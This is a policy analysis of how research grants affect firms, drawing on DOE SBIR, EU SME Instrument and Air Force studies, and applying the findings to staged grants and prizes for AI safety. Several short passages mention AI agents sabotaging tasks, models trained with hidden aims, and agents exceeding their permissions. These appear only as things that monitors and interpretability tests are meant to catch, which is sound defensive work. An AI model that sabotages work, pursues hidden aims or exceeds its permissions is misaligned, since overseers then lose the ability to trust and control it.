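The DOE rankings run from 1995 to 2013 and come from two offices, one for renewable energy and energy efficiency and the other for fossil fuels. They cover 5,021 applications in 428 competitions (Howell 2019, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a later report for the department). Phase 1 paid up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to test an idea. Winners could then apply for Phase 2, which paid up to $1 million over two years. Applicants had to be American for-profit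 firms with fewer than 500 employees, and half were no more than six years old. DOE took no shares in the firms and did not ask them to contribute their own money.

A Phase 1 award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Howell (2014) reported in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, an early draft of the study, that more than two thirds of the effect came within two years. The draft's estimates varied with the method. The gain was between 7 and 12 percentage points, depending on how many ranks on either side of the cutoff she included. Two of the estimates rose to 17 and 23 percentage points when she let the fitted line have a different slope on each side, because a competition with ten applicants and two winners provides very few data points for fitting a line. There is little doubt that the awards had some effect, but the data don't justify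 an estimate as precise as nine percentage points.

The published study also found gains in patents and revenue, according to *The Impact of the DOE SBIR/STTR Programs*, a 2020 review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Citation-weighted patents, which count for more when later patents cite them, rose by at least 30%. The chance of having any revenue doubled, and among firms with revenue the amount rose by 30%. The patent figure depends heavily on the statistical model. In her 2019 report, Howell got about 30% from a model that uses logarithms, which reduces the influence of a few very successful firms. A model of the raw counts showed winners with 2.5 times as many citation-weighted patents.

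For the 2019 report, Howell also matched applicants to census records. Winning a grant raised a firm's employment by about 19% and its revenue by 15%, both measured relative to the year before it applied. It also raised wages by about 11%. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, lists survival among the gains, but the census records showed no effect on whether firms failed.

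The awards helped most where firms would have struggled to raise money elsewhere. In the draft, a Phase 1 award raised the chance of venture capital by 13.6 percentage points for firms less than ten years old and by 4.7 points for older ones. The gain was 18 points in young industries such as solar and wind, compared with 7 points in established ones such as coal and gas. The gain was also smaller when venture capital was plentiful. The patent gains faded for firms that had already won many SBIR awards.

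Howell found no clear sign that winners took investment that would have gone to losers. She checked whether losers did worse in competitions with more winners, and whether the gap between winners and losers was wider when they were in the same city, since venture investors mostly invest close to home. She could not test whether winners drew investment away from firms that had never applied, so the nine points may overstate the gain to the energy industry as a whole.

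### Money or a seal of approval

An award could help a firm raise investment because the firm uses the money to show that its technology works, or because investors take the award as a sign that government experts think highly of the firm. The difference matters to a funder because, if government approval accounted for most of the effect, publishing a list of good proposals could achieve much the same result at almost no cost.

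Howell used DOE's rankings of applicants to test whether an award gives investors useful information about a firm. Investors see which firms won but not how they ranked. The award would be informative only if DOE's ranking predicted which firms do well, and it did not. The share of firms that raised venture capital was roughly flat across ranks among both winners and losers, with a jump at the cutoff between them. An investor who knew that rank did not predict success would therefore ignore the award.

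The argument's weak point is its assumption that investors knew DOE's judgment had no predictive value. If they trusted that judgment, DOE's approval would still have helped companies. Howell interviewed about thirty investors, and nearly all denied trusting DOE's judgment in this way. One, from the venture firm Venrock, told her that the awards had "no signal value" and mattered only if they gave a company time to prove its concept. Investors may not know, or admit, what sways them, but their account is consistent with the evidence from the rankings.

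The Phase 2 results count against a third explanation, that the cash helped just by making the firm richer, so that its founders could sell a smaller share to investors. If that were the reason, the $1 million of Phase 2 should have helped much more than the $150,000 of Phase 1, and it did not. Howell concluded that firms used the Phase 1 money to build and test prototypes, which then persuaded investors. Oscilla Power, a Seattle wave-energy company, won a Phase 1 award in May 2011 to test its generator and moorings. It raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November, and its chief executive credited the tests.

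The size of the award seems to have mattered too. The effect on venture capital was about 9 points in 2008 and 2009, when Phase 1 paid $100,000, and 18 points in 2010 and 2011, when it paid $150,000. But there was also a financial crisis and a surge of federal stimulus spending in those years, so the larger award may not explain the whole difference.

### Why the larger award seemed to do so little

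Phase 2 had no measurable effect on venture capital, revenue or employment. It increased citation-weighted patents, but by much less per dollar than Phase 1. In 2012 DOE spent more on Phase 2 ($112 million on 111 awards) than on Phase 1 ($38 million on 257 awards).

The evidence on Phase 2 is also weaker. Many competitions had only one or two Phase 2 applicants, too few to compare firms on either side of a cutoff, so Howell compared winners with losers directly, controlling for industry and year. If DOE picked the better firms, this method should overstate Phase 2's effect, which makes the lack of an effect more striking. But the draft's estimates were too imprecise to rule out a gain of as much as 12 percentage points in the chance of raising venture capital. Even that would be a poor return on $1 million compared with the nine-point gain from a $150,000 Phase 1 grant.

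Howell's explanation begins with the firms that never applied. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners did not seek Phase 2, and many of the most promising firms were among them. Of the Phase 1 winners that did not apply, 19% raised venture capital within two years of their first award, against 8% of those that did. From interviews with firms and officials, she gives four reasons:

- A firm could not apply if outside investors owned more than half of it, which excluded some of those that had raised the most money.
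- Some firms had changed their business strategy, and Phase 2 had to continue the original project.
- The application and reporting took so much work that a firm with private money often did not bother.
- Some Phase 1 projects had shown that the idea did not work.

The first three reasons removed successful firms from the Phase 2 competition. Those that remained either needed longer to prove themselves or had failed to interest investors. The results are therefore weak evidence of what $1 million would have done for the firms that left. They also do not support abolishing Phase 2, because the chance of winning the larger award may attract some firms to Phase 1. Howell calculates that the 2012 Phase 2 budget could have paid for about 750 more Phase 1 awards, but warns that this is not a recommendation.

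### The European programme and its quality label

The European Union modelled its SME Instrument, a grant scheme for small and medium-sized firms, partly on SBIR. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) covers 176 of the scheme's competitions from 2014 to 2017. Firms from more than 40 countries submitted 14,904 applications and won 719 grants, averaging €1.6 million. The grants usually paid 70% of a project's costs.

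Four experts scored each proposal without seeing one another's scores or knowing how many grants there would be. The funding agency added up the median scores on three criteria, ranked the proposals by their totals and funded them in order until the money ran out. Manipulation was difficult because one expert could do little to change a median. Santoleri and colleagues also considered whether firms might have asked for less money to fit under the budget limit, but winners and losers near the cutoff requested similar amounts.

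The European grants had strong effects on most of the outcomes that Howell had studied.

| Outcome | DOE Phase 1, up to $150,000 | SME Instrument, average €1.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Later outside investment | Venture capital from 10% to 19% | Private equity up 7 to 12 points, against an average of 4% |
| Citation-weighted patents | Up at least 30% | Up 15% to 31% |
| Employees | Up 19% | Up 24% to 33% |
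| Revenue | Chance of any revenue doubled; 30% more among firms with revenue | Up 28% to 48%, with wide uncertainty |

European winners were also less likely to fail. Young and small firms gained most, as in the United States. Firms in poorer countries generally gained more than those in richer ones. Santoleri and colleagues estimate that the programme produced about 0.76 patents per million euros, slightly fewer than the 0.88 to 0.96 they calculate for the DOE awards.

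Results from the two programmes seem to conflict on how large a grant should be. In the American programme, the small award worked and the large one did little. In the European programme, the large grant worked, but Santoleri and colleagues found in an earlier version of their paper that a separate €50,000 grant for testing ideas had no effect. Much of this difference is probably because European firms could apply for the large grant directly, without an earlier phase during which a promising firm might find an investor and leave. The €50,000 grant may also have been too small to pay for a convincing test.

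The European programme allowed a more direct test of whether approval alone helps. About a third of applicants scored at least 12 points out of 15, the minimum for funding, but got no grant because the budget had run out. The agency gave them a certificate, the Seal of Excellence, meant to help them find money elsewhere. Santoleri and colleagues compared the lowest-ranked firms with a seal to the highest-ranked firms without one. None of these firms had a grant, so any difference at the cutoff would have to come from the seal. They found a difference only in revenue, and it disappeared when they changed the number of ranks in the comparison.

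This is better evidence than Howell's indirect test, but a certificate that comes with a rejection may impress investors less than a grant does, and approval backed by €1.6 million could still influence them. Santoleri and colleagues therefore looked at what happened after firms won. Patents rose before private equity did, and the firms with the largest grants accounted for most of the gains. Both findings suggest that the money paid for development, which then attracted investors.

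Levratto and Quignon (2021), in *Innovation Performance and the Signal Effect*, take the opposite view. They compared changes over time in European firms that did and did not receive a subsidy, and found that small proof-of-concept grants increased both patenting and access to credit. They think lenders treated the grant as a sign of the project's quality. But a grant also gives a firm more cash, and a bank might lend to it for that reason instead. The evidence from the seal separates these effects, so it deserves more weight on this question.

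### Grants to academics

Most of the money in the government safety programmes goes to universities and nonprofits, but SBIR and the SME Instrument excluded nonprofits. The closest evidence comes from medical research. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, by Jacob and Lefgren, compares successful and unsuccessful applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1980 to 2000. It covers standard research grants and postdoctoral fellowships, which support scientists who have recently finished a doctorate.

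Both kinds of award led to about one extra publication over the next five years, a 20% increase for the postdoctoral researchers, who publish less, and a 7% increase for the recipients of research grants. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the gain from research grants may be this small because losers often find other money. If a grant adds four papers for a scientist with no other support, and three quarters of the losers get an equivalent grant elsewhere, the winners average four extra papers and the losers three. The measured effect is then one paper, a quarter of what the grant adds for a scientist with no other support.

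One additional paper is the right estimate of the difference a funder's own grant made to a scientist. It can understate the gain to the field, because the comparison leaves out any research that other funders pay for with the money a public grant frees.

Other studies have mixed results. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared successful and rejected applicants for Russian presidential grants in medicine. After adjusting for earlier publications, it found that winners published no more articles than rejected applicants and received no more citations. The same article mentions a study of physicists in which winners published six more papers than rejected applicants. Such comparisons are more open to bias than comparisons of applicants close to a funding cutoff, so the difference in results may reflect the studies' methods as much as the grants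 themselves.

A count of the lead researcher's publications would also show very little of a grant's effect on the careers of students and junior researchers. The Good Science Project, which studies how to improve science funding, reports that when an NIH laboratory with a single main grant waits 30 days or more for its renewal, its graduate students and postdoctoral researchers become more likely to be without a job later, whether at the university or elsewhere. In a field that is short of trained people, losing them may do more harm than a delayed paper.

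### Benefits to everyone else

The economist Adam Jaffe pointed out that governments justify grants by their benefits to other firms and researchers, but evaluators mostly measure what happens to the recipient. Regression-discontinuity studies have the same limitation, and spillovers can even make a grant look less effective in them. If a losing firm copies a winner's invention and prospers, the measured difference between the two shrinks.

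Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, used another method to measure the wider benefits of the DOE awards. Some US states automatically add their own money when a local firm wins an SBIR award. Two technologies can therefore receive the same federal funding but different totals, depending on which states the winners are in. Myers and Lanahan matched the wording of DOE's topics to patent categories, then checked whether technologies that received more money later produced more patents, regardless of who owned them.

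One study of Department of Energy (DOE) grants estimates that for every patent by a grant recipient, others produced three more. About 60% of these spillovers stayed within the United States. An earlier version of the analysis, which the National Academies used, gave between 0.5 and 2.5 extra patents, depending on how closely a patent had to match DOE's topic. It also found that patenting in other states fell as patenting in the recipient's state rose, perhaps because competitors gave up, but the overall effect was still positive.

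In the earlier analysis, counting only the recipients' own patents, DOE paid about $1 million for each patent loosely related to its topic and about $3.5 million for each one that closely matched it. This difference matters to any funder with a specific purpose. Myers and Lanahan also found that many of the spillovers occurred in technologies quite different from those DOE had targeted.

This is mostly good news for an energy department, since a better battery is useful even if the grant's topic was solar panels. It is less comforting for AI safety, where the spillover may be a more capable model, as with RLHF. A grant with that result would look like an unusually large success if judged by a count of patents or papers.

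### How much carries over to AI safety

Patents and venture capital can miss good safety work, and they can also make a move away from it look like success. If a firm won a grant to build a monitor for AI agents, used the grant to help raise $20 million and then switched to selling the agents, Howell's measures would count the grant as a success.

Cuts in federal funding for researchers at American universities, for example, would have looked like a success if judged by patents alone. Howell and four colleagues followed researchers at 22 universities and found that when federal funding fell, the researchers' chance of being named on a patent doubled, but they published less, especially basic research and papers in leading journals. This was partly because they had turned to private funders, which usually want to own the results.

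Howell's explanation for the success of Phase 1 applies to AI safety better than her estimates of its effects do. A small award helps when a team can quickly build something and show a sceptical outsider that it works. For example, a group with a new agent monitor could test it within nine months on agents told to sabotage their tasks, then take the results to a lab or a foundation. The DOE studies offer little guidance on funding slower work, such as developing a theory of alignment.

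Applicants' access to other funding also matters. A well-known safety group that loses a government competition in 2026 can apply to Coefficient Giving and several other foundations, much as the NIH applicants seem to have found other grants. A newcomer from another field, with a promising idea but no record that funders recognise, is more like a young solar company. If the pattern in the energy and European studies holds, the same grant will make more difference to the newcomer. This is an inference from studies of commercial firms, and a newcomer without experienced colleagues may be more likely to fail.

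The result on quality labels is harder to apply to AI safety. Venture investors did not respond to the European Seal of Excellence, perhaps because they judge companies on commercial prospects that government reviewers are not good at assessing. A safety foundation has much the same goals as the UK AI Security Institute and is short of staff to read proposals, so it might find the institute's reviews useful. The Alignment Project could give a similar certificate to the 41 shortlisted proposals it turned down, but sharing the full reviews, with the applicants' permission, would give a foundation far more information.

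Regression discontinuity measures a grant's effect only on applicants near the cutoff. This estimate is useful for deciding whether to enlarge a programme slightly, since the extra money would go to those who just missed out. The estimate is a poor guide to the effect on the strongest applicants if reviewers can recognise them. In the DOE data, rank did not predict success, so the effect may have been similar for all the winners, but AI safety reviewers could be better or worse at ranking applicants than DOE's officials.

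The method also needs many applicants close to a cutoff, which makes it hard to use for evaluating a safety programme. Howell combined 428 competitions and Santoleri and colleagues combined 176, whereas the Alignment Project has held one.

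## Designing a staged grant

A funder designing a staged grant has to choose a topic, the size and length of each phase, what a project must show to move to the next phase, and who will judge it. SBIR, the American programme for small firms, is the obvious model. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme is a useful second case because its designers stopped two of its planned phases after AI advanced faster than they expected.

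### SBIR's phases and amounts

Congress created SBIR in 1982. Any federal agency that spends at least $100 million a year on outside research must set aside 3.2% of that money for the programme, and 11 agencies now take part. They committed $4.4 billion to SBIR awards in the 2022 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026).

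Phase 1 tests an idea and usually lasts 6 to 12 months. Phase 2 develops the idea, usually over about two years. In Phase 3, the firm sells the product to private customers or a government agency, without SBIR funding. The legal publisher Mondaq gives the current award ceilings as $323,090 for Phase 1 and $2,153,927 for Phase 2. To pay more, an agency needs a waiver from the Small Business Administration (SBA), according to SBA's *About SBIR and STTR*.

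Agencies set their own amounts below those ceilings. The table combines the terms of the NSF's 2026 call with figures from Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA shifts SBIR/STTR to BAA model with higher funding caps* (2026) and SBA's *Participating Federal Agencies*.

| Agency | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | Up to $305,000 | Up to $1,250,000 |
| NASA | Up to $225,000 | Up to $1,275,000 |
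| Department of Agriculture | $125,000 to $175,000 | $600,000 |

The NSF also screens firms before the first phase. Each firm submits a short "Project Pitch", and only invited firms may submit a full proposal. Firms can apply for both phases at once through a "Fast-Track" award, which provides $400,000 for the first phase and up to $1,155,000 for the second.

### The 2026 law

SBIR's legal authority expired on October 1, 2025, and agencies stopped issuing new calls. President Trump signed the law that restored the programme on April 13, 2026, and it now runs until September 30, 2031. The lapse lasted six months, but NSF applicants had to wait almost ten, until July 27, 2026, for the first deadline under the relaunched programme. A firm with $300,000 and four employees could easily fail in that time, however good its Phase 1 results. To avoid such a gap, a safety funder should set aside the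 Phase 2 budget before it starts Phase 1.

The law also created "strategic breakthrough awards" of up to $30 million, meant to carry a prototype into use. According to Wiley Rein (2026), in *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider*, a firm must already have won a Phase 2 award, use market research to show that its technology solves a clearly defined problem, and match the award dollar for dollar with new private capital or new government money from outside SBIR's first two phases. The agency has 90 days to complete the contract, can tie payments to milestones, and can spread the work over at most 48 months.

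The Department of Defense has stricter terms. At least a fifth of the match must be new defence money, and a senior official must commit to putting the technology in the department's budget plan. A firm seeking the full $30 million would need at least $6 million from the department and could raise up to $24 million from investors or other agencies.

Sources differ on how much agencies can legally spend on these awards. The Congressional Research Service puts the limit at 0.5% of an agency's SBIR funds, while Wiley Rein puts it at 0.5% of the agency's whole budget for outside research. The first limit would have given all agencies combined about $22 million in 2022, less than the $30 million maximum for a single award. The second limit is roughly 30 times higher and fits that maximum far better.

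A matching rule makes sense for a product that customers will eventually pay for, but it would exclude nearly everyone doing safety research with no commercial use. The match also comes late. In the energy department's programme, many of the most promising firms never applied for Phase 2, and they could not get a breakthrough award either.

### Choosing the topic

A call for proposals can specify a product or let applicants suggest one. The US Air Force has used both approaches at the same time. Its older SBIR competitions, which it calls Conventional, ask for very specific products, such as a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added Open competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology the Air Force might need.

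*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared Open and Conventional competitions using regression discontinuity. Its main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. In both kinds of competition, three officials independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects, and the budget determined the cutoff. The firms never saw their scores. An Open award was worth about $50,000 over three months, and a Conventional award was worth $150,000 over nine months.

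| Outcome after a Phase 1 award | Open | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | Up 11.4 points | No clear effect |
| Venture capital | Up about 12 points | No effect |
| Any patent | Up 8.9 points | No gain, possibly a fall |
| Patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | Up 7 points | No effect |
| Further SBIR awards | No effect | More likely, on weak evidence |

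The smaller, shorter award did better on every outcome the Air Force cared about. The margins of error are wide, especially for defence contracts, so the ranking of the two designs is more reliable than the estimated differences between them.

Part of the gap between the programmes may exist because Open competitions attracted better firms. Almost 10% of Open applicants already had venture capital, against 2% of Conventional ones. Howell and colleagues found that the results barely changed when they controlled for each firm's age, size and technology. Among 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition before trying an Open one, an Open award still raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the Conventional programme, winners of the broader competitions produced more patents than winners of the narrower ones. By the study's most cautious estimate,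 differences the data don't capture could still account for up to half of the gap in defence contracts and venture capital.

The energy department's awards resembled the Air Force's Conventional awards but worked well, which seems to contradict the Air Force results. Howell and colleagues point out that the department's topics are less specific than the Air Force's and that more of its winners are newcomers.

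Most safety funders would have difficulty copying the Air Force's Open awards because they don't buy anything. A firm with an Open award had to look for a part of the Air Force that might buy its product, and could then tell investors that an enormous customer was interested. This may be why $50,000 had such large effects when the European Union's €50,000 grants for testing ideas had none. A government testing institute might adopt a new evaluation, and a frontier lab might adopt a monitor, but an open call with no likely user would lack much of what made the Air Force's version work.

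Open calls also draw firms that want to sell an existing product to a new customer. The Air Force wanted that, but a safety funder would risk paying for ordinary product development.

Safety funders would probably do better to specify the problem and the test, and leave the method open. For example, a funder that wants to catch AI agents sabotaging their work could accept any method that detects sabotage by agents the applicants have not seen, rather than require a particular technique, such as a statistical test on the model's internal activity. The Air Force study did not test this combination, although the better results from less specific Conventional topics give it some support.

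### How much to spend before the gate

Suppose a funder has $24 million for projects that cost $1.2 million each, and one project in five would produce a useful result if fully funded. Funding 20 projects outright would yield four useful results.

The funder could instead split each project into a first phase costing $0.2 million and a second costing $1 million. A gate that passes 80% of the good projects and 30% of the bad ones lets through 40% of all projects. The average cost per project started is $0.6 million, so the funder can start 40. Eight of them are good, and 6.4 of those get through on average. If the gate passes 40% of both good and bad projects, the costs are the same but only 3.2 good ones get through on average.

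| | Funded outright | Informative gate | Uninformative gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Projects completed | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Good results | 4 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

Staging pays only if the gate is informative. In general, with a budget *B*, phase costs *c*₁ and *c*₂, and a share *g* of good projects, a gate that passes a share *a* of the good ones and *b* of the bad ones yields

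*B* × *g* × *a* / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ × [*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*])

good results. With the costs in this example, that beats outright funding when *a* is greater than 0.2 + 0.8*b*. A gate that passes 30% of bad projects must pass more than 44% of good ones just to break even.

The first phase also has to be cheap. If it costs $0.5 million and the second $0.7 million, the same informative gate yields 4.9 good results instead of 6.4, because the funder spends more on failing projects before it can stop them. But if the first phase is too small to produce evidence, the funder has to guess which projects to continue. The right budget is the cost of the cheapest experiment that would change a sceptical reviewer's mind, and that cost varies a lot between fields. Testing a monitor on a few thousand agent tasks might cost $200,000. For a theory of alignment there may be no such experiment, so a funder would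 do better to pay for fewer theorists for longer.

The calculation also assumes that the funder can find 40 projects as good as the first 20, which is doubtful in a field short of experienced people. If only one in ten of the extra projects is good, staging still does better, but by much less. The informative gate then yields 4.8 good results, with $1 million left over.

### How long a phase should last

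Safety research is unusual in that the systems it studies change while the grant is running. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks. It then works out the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes on half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/3.6 over a grant phase of *m* months.

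| Length of phase | Example | Rise in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | A sprint in Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity work | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | Air Force Open Phase 1 | 1.8 times |
| 9 months | Air Force Conventional Phase 1 | 5.7 times |
| 12 months | An AI Forge project | 10 times |
| 24 months | A typical SBIR Phase 2 | 100 times |

The last row extrapolates the trend a long way, and the doubling time is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates it at about 131 days for the period since 2023, which means task length grows sevenfold in a year. The best public models can now do tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. Either rate is a problem for a grant, because a team that designs a monitor for those agents could finish a year later and find agents doing work that takes a person almost seven weeks.

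A project can go out of date because the model it studies has changed, or because newer models can do the research themselves. The second risk is smaller when the work depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A grant to write software that a computer can check is much more likely to be overtaken by newer models than a grant to work out what an evaluation should measure.

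Shorter phases help only if decisions are also quick. At the Challenge Fund's pace, a ten-week wait could follow each three-month phase. The team would then spend over 40% of its time without funding, and its best engineer might leave. The funder could keep paying the team during the review. For a six-month, $200,000 phase, two extra months would cost about $67,000 per team, so a faster review is worth some effort.

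For longer projects, the funder can keep the research question fixed and let the team change the model and the method. It could hold back some of the computing budget for testing on whatever model is current when the project ends. SBIR's rule that Phase 2 must continue the original project, which drove some energy firms away, is particularly unsuitable for such projects.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, gave its Safeguarded AI programme a budget of £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 and will run until the end of 2027. Its aim was to show that powerful AI could do useful work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees of safety. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only if a proof showed that the risk of harm stayed below an agreed limit.

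The programme had three parts. Mathematicians and software engineers would build tools for describing a system and checking proofs about it. A machine-learning organisation would adapt frontier AI to use those tools. Other teams would then try the result in areas such as energy, clinical trials and telecommunications.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* and its archived calls show that ARIA split funding for the machine-learning part of the programme into two phases. Phase 1 funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. In Phase 2, a single nonprofit was to receive £18 million. ARIA issued the Phase 1 call on April 2, 2025, but cancelled the competition less than eight months later, shortly before the Phase 2 applications were due.

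David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, gave his reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the nonprofit was meant to develop would soon arrive "by default". He had already concluded that he would probably choose none of the teams. ARIA moved the £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to the mathematical tools.

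ARIA then dropped the planned Phase 2 for applications such as energy and clinical trials, and turned to cybersecurity. Existing Phase 1 projects could finish, and a few might get extensions. One application team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled how the chains operate. Good work of this kind could no longer lead to Phase 2 funding.

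Speed was only part of the explanation. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, also reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She wants the programme to help society withstand AI-enabled attacks instead. The theory grants continued, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 11 of them as active.

Staging protected most of the £18 million. If ARIA had awarded the whole sum in April 2025, it would have paid for work that its director thought the labs would do anyway. The decision had little to do with how well the Phase 1 teams performed, since even an excellent team would have lost its chance. A stage gate can therefore be useful even when reviewers cannot tell good projects from bad, if the funder uses it to check whether the project is still needed. The staging calculation does not include this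 benefit.

The cancellation also had drawbacks. Teams had spent months preparing for a competition that never took place, and good applicants may hesitate to enter the next one. ARIA had also wanted a nonprofit with strong governance and security, which a better commercial model does not provide. It is now impossible to know whether that organisation would have been worth £18 million.

ARIA's newer cybersecurity call has much shorter steps. Teams work in eight-week sprints to build critical software with machine-checked proofs that it is secure, and a separate "red team" attacks each system. ARIA reviews applications in quarterly batches and reserves the right to fund nobody in a given quarter. Reserving that right is sensible, because a funder with a quota will fund weak projects when strong ones are scarce.

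### What to ask for at the gate

A first phase often ends with a document. The Air Force's Open winners delivered a report, and Safeguarded AI's machine-learning teams delivered proposals. Documents take little effort to review, but they partly reflect how well a team writes. For safety research, the gate should, where possible, include a test run by someone outside the team.

For an interpretability project that claims to find hidden aims by looking inside a model, the funder could pay an independent group to prepare 20 models, half of them trained to pursue a hidden aim, and ask the team to say which are which. If the pass mark is 15 correct answers, a team that guessed would pass about 2% of the time. A method that classifies 80% of models correctly would pass about 80% of the time, and one that classifies 65% correctly would pass about 25% of the time. If good projects have the higher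 accuracy and bad ones the lower, this gate is slightly better than the informative one in the $24 million example.

The team should also have to beat a cheaper method, such as simply questioning the models. If questioning identifies 17 of the 20, an interpretability method that identifies 16 has added nothing yet. Two further checks would be worth paying for:

- The team predicts how changing a particular internal feature will alter the model's behaviour, and the independent group makes the change.
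- The team repeats part of the test on a larger or newer model, since a method that works only on last year's small model is a weak candidate for another $1 million.

Planted aims may be easier to find than aims that arise on their own in training, so a pass would justify more research but would not prove that the method works on real systems. A team that fails but explains convincingly why the approach cannot work has still produced a useful result. The funder should publish it, end the project and let the team apply again with another idea.

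A security product needs different evidence, because it has to withstand attacks without disrupting customers' work. Suppose a firm sells software that stops AI agents from exceeding their permissions. Hired attackers should get a fixed amount of time, full documentation and a reward for breaking it. The firm should also report how often the software blocks legitimate actions. If a customer's agents take 10,000 legitimate actions a day, blocking 1% of them means 100 interruptions, and the customer will probably switch the product off.

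Testing by attack has good precedent. Ammann recounts that in HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, software components with mathematical proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. For a product, the funder should also ask for a trial at an outside organisation, preferably one that pays, because a letter expressing interest commits the sender to nothing.

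### Who decides

ARIA needed very few people to cancel the competition. Dalrymple mentioned his doubts to the agency's chief technology officer, who asked why they didn't stop it immediately, and the chief executive agreed to do so during a call. Few government funders could have acted so quickly. But the same freedom would let a director drop a good project for a bad reason, with no outside reviewer to object.

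The Air Force is at the other extreme, since none of its three scorers can easily change whether a firm gets funded. The NSF uses both outside reviewers and a programme officer, who must invite Phase 2 winners before they can apply for a breakthrough award.

A safety programme could divide the decision between independent testers, who would report whether a project had met the standard written into its grant, and the programme director, who would decide whether the work was still worth doing and give reasons in public. The director should not be the only judge of performance, because people who choose a project tend to want it to succeed. In the $24 million example, if attachment to existing projects raised the pass rate for bad projects from 30% to 60%, the yield would fall from 6.4 good results to 4.6, eliminating most of the benefit of staging.

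### Which safety firms suit SBIR

SBIR is meant to produce things people buy. The NSF scores every proposal on "Commercial Potential" as well as scientific merit and benefit to society. Security companies meet this test most easily. The SBA lists a 2026 Phase 1 award from the Navy to Oceanit Laboratories for software that finds and repairs vulnerabilities in other programs without their source code. The military has a lot of old software, so the customer is easy to identify.

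Some security firms are so well funded that a $300,000 award would change little for them. Corma, which trains AI to defend against cyberattacks, raised $60 million soon after deploying its first model (Forlini, *Corma raises $60M from Sequoia, Khosla Ventures*, 2026). Armadin, another start-up in the field, was valued at more than $2.5 billion (Business Standard, *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn*, 2026).

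The better candidates are smaller firms at an earlier stage. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, describes Sequent, a London start-up that raised $2.2 million for an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. SBIR is for American firms, so Sequent would not qualify, but a similar American start-up that had not yet found investors would suit the programme well. So would a young firm selling tools for monitoring AI agents to banks or hospitals, which have their own reasons to want them.

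Firms that evaluate frontier models are a harder case because their possible customers are a few labs and government institutes, and a firm that depends on the labs for revenue may hesitate to publish unfavourable results about them. A government contract for the evaluations would help such a firm more than a grant designed for firms that can reach a mass market.

Most work in interpretability and alignment theory has no customers. A researcher could start a company and promise investors a debugging tool, but that promise would then shape the research. Nonprofits such as FAR.AI and Redwood Research cannot apply to SBIR. Its sister programme, Small Business Technology Transfer, pays for work at universities and other nonprofit research institutions, but a small firm has to lead the project, and the NSF judges it on the same commercial criterion as SBIR projects.

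## Setting an inducement prize

An inducement prize needs a funder who can describe success in advance and recognise it without spending much time or money, but unlike an SBIR award, it does not need a customer. Describing and recognising success has been the main difficulty for AI safety prizes so far.

### When a prize beats a grant

A prize is more suitable when the funder can specify the goal, can cheaply check whether an entry meets it, and does not know who is most likely to succeed, and when entrants can pay for their own work until they win. In the online forum essay *AI safety prizes*, OscarD (2026) adds that publicity helps, because people will work harder for a famous prize than its cash value would justify.

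A team has a financial reason to enter if its chance of winning, *p*, times the prize, *V*, is greater than the cost of an attempt, *c*:

*p* × *V* > *c*

Suppose a funder offers $1 million for the best entry, an attempt costs $100,000, and all teams are equally good.

| Entrants | Chance of winning | Average winnings per team | Average profit per team | Total cost to teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
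| 2 | 50% | $500,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| 5 | 20% | $200,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| 10 | 10% | $100,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 11 | 9% | $91,000 | −$9,000 | $1,100,000 |

Teams have a reason to enter as long as entering is profitable, so entry stops at *V*/*c* teams, here ten, when their combined spending equals the prize. This is good value if they try ten different approaches to a hard problem, but if all ten build the same thing, nine have wasted their money. Competing teams also have a reason to hide early results and useful tools. OscarD suggests smaller prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners share those results.

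A prize has an advantage over grants when teams know their own chances of success better than the funder does. Suppose two teams each have a 50% chance of solving a problem, eight others each have a 5% chance, and an attempt costs $1 million. A funder that cannot tell them apart and gives grants to two at random spends $2 million for a 26% chance of a solution. If it offers a $3 million prize instead, only the two strong teams have a reason to enter. The chance of a solution rises to 75%, and the funder pays $2.25 million on average. But a funder that can recognise the strong teams can get the same 75% chance for $2 million by giving them grants.

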